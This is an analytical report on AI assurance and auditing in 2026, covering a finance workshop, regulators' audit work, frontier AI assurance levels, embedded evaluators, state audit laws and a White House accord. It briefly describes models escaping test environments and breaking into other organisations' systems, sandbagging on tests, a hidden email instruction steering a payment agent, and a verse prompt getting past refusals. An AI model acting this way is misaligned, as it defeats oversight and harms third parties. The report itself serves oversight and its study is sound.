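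Banks already employ staff to check models, and regulators ask about the results. On 17 April 2026 the Alan Turing Institute and a regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, held a workshop on how to evaluate newer AI systems in finance. More than 30 people took part, from organisations including Barclays, HSBC, Morgan Stanley, Aviva and the Bank of England. This account comes from *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* by Goel, one of the organisers, who followed the Chatham House Rule and took responsibility for any errors himself.

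Lukasz Szpruch opened the day with a talk on governing agents according to what they can do. A bank would list an agent's capabilities and attach risks and controls to each one. Participants asked what counts as a capability, and how the risk changes when an agent has several. For example, an agent that only reads customers' emails or only makes payments might be fairly safe, but one that does both could pay a criminal who hides an instruction in an email.

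Goel then ran an anonymous poll. These are some of the leading answers:

| Subject | Leading answer |
|---|---|
| Where firms use the newer systems most | Operations and internal productivity |
| The most underestimated risk | Failures that appear only in live, connected systems |
| The best evidence of how an agent will behave in use | Stress tests and hostile tests, ahead of benchmarks and sandboxes |
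| One of the hardest things to show credibly | That monitoring would catch a harmful failure in time |
| What firms, regulators and academics will disagree about most | What counts as sufficient evidence |
| The likely biggest regret | Investing too little in AI-assisted testing and in monitoring |

In a group of 30, each person accounts for more than three percentage points, so a leading answer may be ahead by only a vote or two. Goel notes that other risks came close behind the most underestimated one, and that the question about evidence left out live testing. The result therefore shows what evidence people would choose if they couldn't observe the agent in real use. That is a reasonable question for a bank to ask before launch, but the result doesn't show what people would choose if live testing were an option.

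The result about disagreement is a forecast, since nobody at the workshop measured how much the groups disagree. Goel describes the audience as a balanced mix of industry, regulators and academics, so the organisers could have measured this by giving everyone the same test results and asking each person privately whether they would let the agent go live.

The file might cover an agent that handles disputed card payments and got 980 of 1,000 test cases right. The manager who wants to launch it might be satisfied with 98%. A model checker might ask whether the 20 errors were small delays or refusals to refund victims of fraud. A regulator might want to know how many of the test customers were elderly or spoke little English. If the three groups gave different verdicts on the same file, their reasons would show which evidence a common standard needs to require.

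The day's other sessions suggest why they might differ. A panel of three current and former heads of model risk management said that how much testing is enough depends on the worst that could happen, and that even a 5% error rate can be huge in some settings. Participants in one of the two breakout groups complained of too many metrics and dashboards and too little clarity about which results are acceptable. Staff who build or run an AI system often didn't know what evidence to prepare. More measurements won't help these banks much until someone decides what results are required.

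Participants also disagreed about who should grade an agent's work. The panel thought a language model could judge a summary but was much less suited to judging an agent's decisions and logic. In the other breakout group, people questioned whether human graders are as reliable as their reputation suggests, because they often disagree with one another unless they get detailed rules. Some suggested that an AI judge following the same rules might give auditors a clearer record. Both groups still wanted people to help calibrate the tests. Most of the Singapore testers who used AI judges had checked them against experts, but this workshop did not run such a check.

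The panel also warned that business teams may find ways around testing if it takes too long. Most current uses were still fairly low-risk, but the panel saw a strong desire to put agents in front of customers, and business pressure was growing faster than firms' capacity to manage the risks.

Participants described systems from outside suppliers as one of their biggest risks. A bank may only be able to send inputs to a supplier's model and examine the outputs, and may have little power to demand more. None of the organisations that Goel names is mainly a supplier of AI models, so participants heard this complaint from the suppliers' customers without a response from suppliers. No consumer group seems to have taken part either. When participants discussed how to measure an agent's usefulness, and for whom, the measures were cost, time, productivity and revenue. Bank customers might have added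 how quickly they can reach a person when the agent makes a mistake.

The workshop produced a useful list of research problems from people who deal with them at work. Participants also supported sharing information about incidents more systematically, so that one bank can learn from another's mistakes. Testers could then design tests around real failures, and firms could start sharing before there is an agreed benchmark.

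### Designing a service at Imperial

Participants in the forum at Imperial College London worked on the assurance service itself. The hosts wanted to sketch a blueprint for practical third-party services, using what London's older assurance professions had learned over centuries. Ralton calls this an "immodest goal". The head of Imperial's Strategic Design Studio planned and ran the design sprints, which included people from business, government, universities and learned societies.

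A sprint is a short exercise in which a group works through a problem and produces a rough design. In one invented example, a tax authority uses AI to pick returns for investigation. The group would have to decide whether the assessor works for the tax authority, parliament or taxpayers. If the assessor's report is for taxpayers, it needs to explain how they can challenge a selection, but too much detail about how the system selects returns could help people cheat. The group might settle on a full report for a watchdog and a short one for the public.

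No blueprint from the forum seems to have been published, so outsiders can't compare the designs or try them with a real client and deadline and incomplete records. Ralton's account doesn't mention patients, taxpayers or policyholders among the participants, although the scenarios involved decisions that affect them. Their absence is a practical problem as well as a question of fairness, because a designer can guess whether a patient would understand a certificate on a mental health app, but showing a draft to ten patients would be quick and would probably improve it.

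### The regulators' skill-share group

Regulators have been learning to carry out audits themselves. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four of them, including the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. It runs an internal group where their staff share experience of auditing AI systems at the firms they regulate. DRCF (2026) announced a refreshed version of the group in April.

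In November 2025 the group compared each regulator's legal powers to investigate a firm's AI. In March 2026 it discussed how to use formal powers to obtain information, including how to ask questions that get useful answers. For example, if a regulator asks the bank whether it tests its loan system for bias, the bank can just answer yes. The regulator learns much more by asking for the results of the last four tests, the number of applicants in each age group and the name of the person who accepted the results.

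The group planned to spend part of 2026 on how to test with live and artificial data, and to look at certification for systems and assessors. These topics overlap heavily with the consortium's work, but a regulator can require firms to hand over information, while the consortium can only recommend that they share it. Regulators could help the consortium by explaining which evidence they would accept from a private assessor, which would give firms a stronger reason to pay for that evidence.

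Because the group is internal, regulators can discuss unfinished investigations and their own mistakes, but outsiders have to take its results largely on trust. DRCF believes the sessions are already speeding up learning, but it gives no example of an audit they changed. The group invites outside experts to contribute, and regulators outside DRCF can ask to join.

Buckley wants regulators to go further and publish shared expectations for AI assurance, through DRCF and with the many infrastructure regulators outside it. A published draft would give assessors something definite to work towards and let people who did not attend these workshops object before it became settled practice.

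## Audits of the companies that build the most capable models, 2024 to 2026

A bank often can't see inside the AI models it buys from suppliers, as participants complained at the April 2026 workshop on AI agents in finance. A few developers build the most capable of these models, so an audit of one developer could help thousands of customers who can't check the models themselves. In 2026, Illinois required such audits, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

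### A workshop and a plan for reporting flaws

In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton held an online workshop on the future of third-party AI evaluation. Participants discussed legal protection for outside evaluators, more standard methods and shared terms. Several of the organisers and speakers helped write *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, March 2025), which deals with the narrower question of what should happen when somebody outside a company finds a flaw in its model.

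For years, researchers who find a security hole in software have been able to report it to the maker, which may pay a reward and promise not to sue. Longpre and colleagues wanted a similar system for general-purpose AI, with a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a way to pass reports on to other developers, since the same trick often works on several models. If a researcher found that a chatbot would explain how to make a poison when asked in verse, her report would record the model version, the prompt and how often it worked, and a coordinator would alert other companies.

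The overlap in people suggests that the workshop helped shape the paper. But some of the same researchers had already called for legal protection in early 2024, so at least that idea predates the workshop.

Flaw reports take few resources and anyone can send one, but they cover only what an outsider can access. A researcher using a public chatbot can't tell whether managers overruled a failed safety test or how well the company guards the model against theft.

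### Why auditors would examine the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, and its first author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2020 report that called for an auditing task force. The paper reports that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Companies often left the methods out of their published accounts of outside tests, and sometimes didn't name the evaluators. Evaluators who saw confidential information usually worked under private contracts, and the company could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

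The authors want auditors to have secure access to confidential information about the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can still give a false picture. They describe four ways this can happen:

- **The auditor examines the wrong system.** The public chatbot has good safeguards, but an internal research model with wider permissions has few.
- **The company changes the settings.** The auditor tests a model with a strict filter, and the company later relaxes the filter or gives the model a new tool.
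- **Safe parts make an unsafe whole.** A model refuses a dangerous request in a chat, but helps with it when an agent breaks the job into small steps.
- **The weak point is elsewhere.** The product is secure, but thieves can copy the model from a poorly protected research server and run it without any safeguards.

Events later in 2026 supported the argument. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. An auditor who looked only at the public products would have had no reason to examine the testing in which these incidents occurred.

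Auditors would therefore examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who can stop a release and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly argues that audits of a model give the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, while audits of systems and governance cover more and stay useful for longer.

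The 2026 proposal covers only four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harm from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out broad social changes, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. An audit like this also couldn't show a bank whether its loan system treats pensioners fairly. According to the proposal, particular uses still need their own assessments.

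### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how sure an auditor is of a conclusion and how much the auditor had to take on trust to reach it. The costs below are the authors' guesses, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Usually one system, tested through an interface with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–600,000 |
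| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the models' inner workings; safety documents; records of decisions; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't trying to deceive | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, the training data, and major decisions as managers make them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
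| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, the chips themselves and unannounced visits | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company claims that it tests every new model for hacking skills before employees can use it. An AAL-1 auditor would read the policy and might spend three weeks running hacking tests on one model. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests, read the records of who approved the model, and check that the model in use is the one the company tested. Neither auditor could rule out that the company had left a model off its list of models.

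To look for an undisclosed model, an AAL-3 auditor would try to account for the company's computing power. If the company ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, it used 9 million chip-days. The auditor might find records of 5.5 million for known training runs, 3 million for serving customers, and 200,000 for repairs and idle time. The missing 300,000 chip-days could run 10,000 chips for a month. The gap might come from careless record-keeping or from a model that nobody had mentioned to the auditor.

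This check is only as reliable as the records, which is one reason AAL-3 isn't yet feasible. The paper calls for cryptographic proof of how the company used its chips, but says accounting for computing power is technically hard. Auditors would also need to inspect valuable models without exposing them to theft. The secure enclaves that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried could help, but by January 2026 the trials had covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

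At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company is doing its best to cheat, as one country might assume of another under an arms treaty. They would have to confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips, partly by taking samples apart. They would need several separate teams, so that deceiving one wouldn't be enough. One suggested use is in agreements between the United States and China.

In January 2026 the authors thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 could be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

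Even a well-equipped auditor may have trouble evaluating the models. A model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and an AAL-2 auditor would look for signs of this in the model's inner workings. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

For the same reason, the paper recommends against keeping a report valid for a fixed period. It proposes reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a major training run, release or serious incident, and monitoring a product's settings continuously. If the company gave an audited model access to email, the part of the report based on the model's old settings would lapse.

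Customers could easily mistake the level for a rating of a company's safeguards. An AAL-3 auditor might be very confident that the safeguards are very poor, so a bank that sees "AAL-3" in a supplier's brochure still needs to read the auditor's conclusion.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 several frontier developers called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed the idea and set out five conditions:

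1. The evaluator is independent. No frontier developer owns or governs it or gives it other significant business, and its pay doesn't depend on what it finds.
2. Each company brings in several evaluators with different expertise and lets them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. The company can remove sensitive details only through a short process with limited grounds.
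4. The company can't punish an evaluator for an unflattering report, for example by suing it, and the evaluator's funding is secure enough to survive one.
5. Evaluators see the same systems, data and documents as senior employees who do similar work, and can talk to staff in private.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several evaluation organisations, which could get more work if companies accept the conditions. But some of the conditions would make that work harder to get. For example, a consultancy that earns a lot from helping a developer sell its models couldn't evaluate that developer.

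Anthropic announced its first arrangement, with the large consulting company Accenture, on the same day as the letter. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture will test models and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

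A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and *Frontier AI Auditing* counts that review among the first AAL-1 audits. The new access goes well beyond what AAL-1 requires, but the higher levels require more than access.

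Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may find it hard to meet this standard because it helps businesses and governments use AI, and if much of that work involves Anthropic's models, a harsh report could hurt Accenture's sales. METR has no similar consulting business, but it needs Anthropic's permission to keep working on site.

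Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. One sign of this would be a published finding that Anthropic disputed, or a release that it delayed because of an evaluator. Evaluators who work beside the engineers for a year may come to share their assumptions, so it would help to rotate them and compare their reports with those of people outside the company.

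### Paying the auditor

A developer that pays its auditor can replace it with a more lenient one. Accountants have the same problem, and *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Enron and Wirecard scandals as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI have very few potential clients. An auditor that worked for all six companies in the White House agreement, and charged each the same, would lose a sixth of its income if one left.

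The paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for easy terms. Auditors at AAL-2 would need income from a range of sources. A non-profit body with government backing would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for US accounting firms.

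Those measures limit the damage, but the developer is still the customer. AAL-3 goes further and requires funding from someone other than the audited company. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

Every frontier developer could pay into a common fund, with an independent body choosing the auditors. At $1 million each, yearly AAL-2 audits of six companies would cost about $6 million a year. Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in evaluation capacity. That covers far more than audit fees, but it suggests that money isn't the main obstacle. Developers may be much less willing to let someone else choose who sees their secrets. They could have a right to object to an auditor on security grounds, provided that somebody else decides whether the objection is reasonable.

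### Laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

Three states passed laws on independent AI auditors in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the four measures. The coalition is enthusiastic about them, but it is an advocacy group that commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills.

| State | Law | What it does |
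|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on auditors' access, keeping records and publishing results |
| California | SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups of stakeholders to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
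| Virginia | HB 797 | Has a legislative commission study how to license independent auditors and recommend a law |

Only the Illinois law requires audits. It also requires each developer to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance, and update it every year. Before releasing a new or modified frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report.

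The framework gives auditors something definite to check, but the developer writes it. A company might promise to test its models for help with biological weapons "where appropriate", skip the test for a model it considered harmless, and still comply with its framework. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, since it lets a company set its own limit for unfair treatment. Auditors could partly make up for this by comparing each framework with those of other developers and reporting where it is unusually vague.

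A yearly audit is probably frequent enough for a company's chain of command, but perhaps not for its models, since a developer could release several between audits. If the law's transparency reports are detailed, auditors can use them to decide which releases to examine more closely. No audits seem to have been published under the Illinois law yet, so nobody can say how thorough they will be.

California has focused instead on who may audit and to what standard. Its law and the Illinois law depend on each other. Registration shows that an auditor has given its details to the state, but unless the state also tests for competence, a poor auditor could register as easily as a good one. The working groups' standards would give customers a better reason to trust the firms that meet them. Most frontier developers are based in California, so auditors who work under the Illinois law may have to register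 there too.

The ban on unregistered auditors could hinder independent research if the state applies it broadly. Gender Shades tested facial recognition products without anybody's permission. If similar work counts as an AI audit, a graduate student might have to register before checking whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish. A narrower reading, limited to people who sell audits, would avoid this and still protect customers from unqualified firms.

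Virginia is considering licensing auditors, which could be stricter than a register because the state would decide which auditors are fit to practise. So far the law only starts a study. If the study goes to plan, legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later statements) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that it asks companies to set up:

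1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

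The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

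The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
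| Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

No date says when the auditors must finish. A company could meet its December commitment by signing a contract on New Year's Eve.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor might help write the standards in January and report in February on whether the company meets them. It would then be judging its own work. A company could avoid this by hiring one firm for advice and another for the audit.

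The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the September accord, an outsider is to assess whether the controls work. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could assess controls in a single visit, but would have to monitor a model over time, with different access and at a different price.

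Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, open methods, and independent checks on the auditors' work.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter rules could bring it customers. Her remedies therefore deserve close scrutiny, particularly accreditation, since there are few agreed standards for auditing frontier developers that an accreditor could apply. But her commercial interest doesn't justify dismissing her objection. New York let almost anyone carry out its bias audits, and the auditors there couldn't agree on who was a legitimate auditor.

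There is still a reasonable case for starting audits before anyone has settled the definitions. Models were already getting into other people's computers in 2026, and none of the technical standards the EU requested in 2023 were in force by early that year. Lawmakers could learn from early audits which kinds of access auditors need and which requests waste time. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

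Early audit practices can be hard to change, however. If six companies settle on brief, private audits, they will be able to cite common practice as an argument against anything more demanding. They could reduce that risk by publishing the auditor's name, the audit's scope, the access granted and the auditor's other business with the company when they sign each contract. Readers could then tell an evaluator with METR's access from a firm hired to spend two weeks reading policy documents.

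The accord also doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer, because none of them has signed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that when only some companies accept audits, the careful ones bear the cost while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest.

### Who gets to write the standards

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out safety standards and good practice for the industry, so the companies under audit would help write the criteria for their own audits. The December meeting followed the same pattern. Besides the companies, Stan names only government officials: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the task force; its vice chairs, Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson; and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. Nobody on the list represents auditors, independent researchers, consumers or workers.

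Under SB 813, a California agency will convene the groups, and the law calls for them to include stakeholders. This gives people outside the industry a better chance of taking part, but doesn't guarantee them much influence. The EU's code of practice was drafted openly, for example, but campaigners still complained that a few companies had privileged access.

A meeting of companies suits some of the work. Engineers from the six firms probably know more than anyone else about how a model gets out of a test environment, they may speak more freely without critics present, and they could agree on a technical fix in weeks. But an auditor also needs to know how much risk is acceptable, and the companies have no special claim to decide that for the people who would suffer the consequences.

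California could make its process more useful than most earlier workshops by publishing who belongs to each group, who pays them, and why the group accepted or rejected each proposal. For example, if developers persuaded a group to drop a requirement for surprise inspections, outsiders could read the reasons and judge whether they are sound.

### How the schemes could fail

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. It says New York City's hiring law was too narrow in scope to change much. The newer schemes risk these failures in different ways.

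| Scheme | Missing important causes of risk | Neglecting common harms | Protecting companies more than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Covers governance and security, but a yearly audit may miss fast changes | Likely, because the law concentrates on catastrophic risk | Depends on how much of each audit the public can read |
| California standards and register | Depends on what the working groups decide | Depends on who is in the groups | Possible if registration passes for proof of quality |
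| White House accord | Covers training and testing, where the recent incidents happened | Likely, because its named risks are mostly hacking and weapons | Likely, because companies choose their auditors, whose findings go to the board |

The accord's questions cover controls during training as well as after release, so they include the test environments that an audit of a finished product would leave out. In this respect the accord does better than its critics might expect, but it could still fail in practice if a company gives its auditor a narrow contract.

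All the schemes are weaker on everyday harms than on catastrophic risks. An audit for catastrophic risk does little for someone who loses a job because of a biased hiring tool, or a benefit because of a bad fraud score. Lawmakers may reasonably decide to deal with the rarest and worst dangers first. But customers could take an audit of a frontier developer as a sign that its models are safe for any purpose, so audit reports should state prominently that they don't cover uses like hiring and fraud scoring.

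The accord is weakest on publication. Its reported terms don't require companies to publish what their auditors find, so a company could advertise an audit without revealing that the auditor was alarmed. The Illinois law does have publication requirements, but a summary with most of the reasoning removed would be of little use to the public.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously hard to build tests that measure what assessors want them to measure, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. Even an independent auditor with full access could therefore rely on a flawed test, a problem that no contract can solve.

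According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models, and the developers fixed those problems before release. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines the public evidence on how companies respond to such evaluations. Under the accord, the company's own board is supposed to make sure that staff fix the problems testers find. Its reported terms do not require the company to delay a release until staff have done so.
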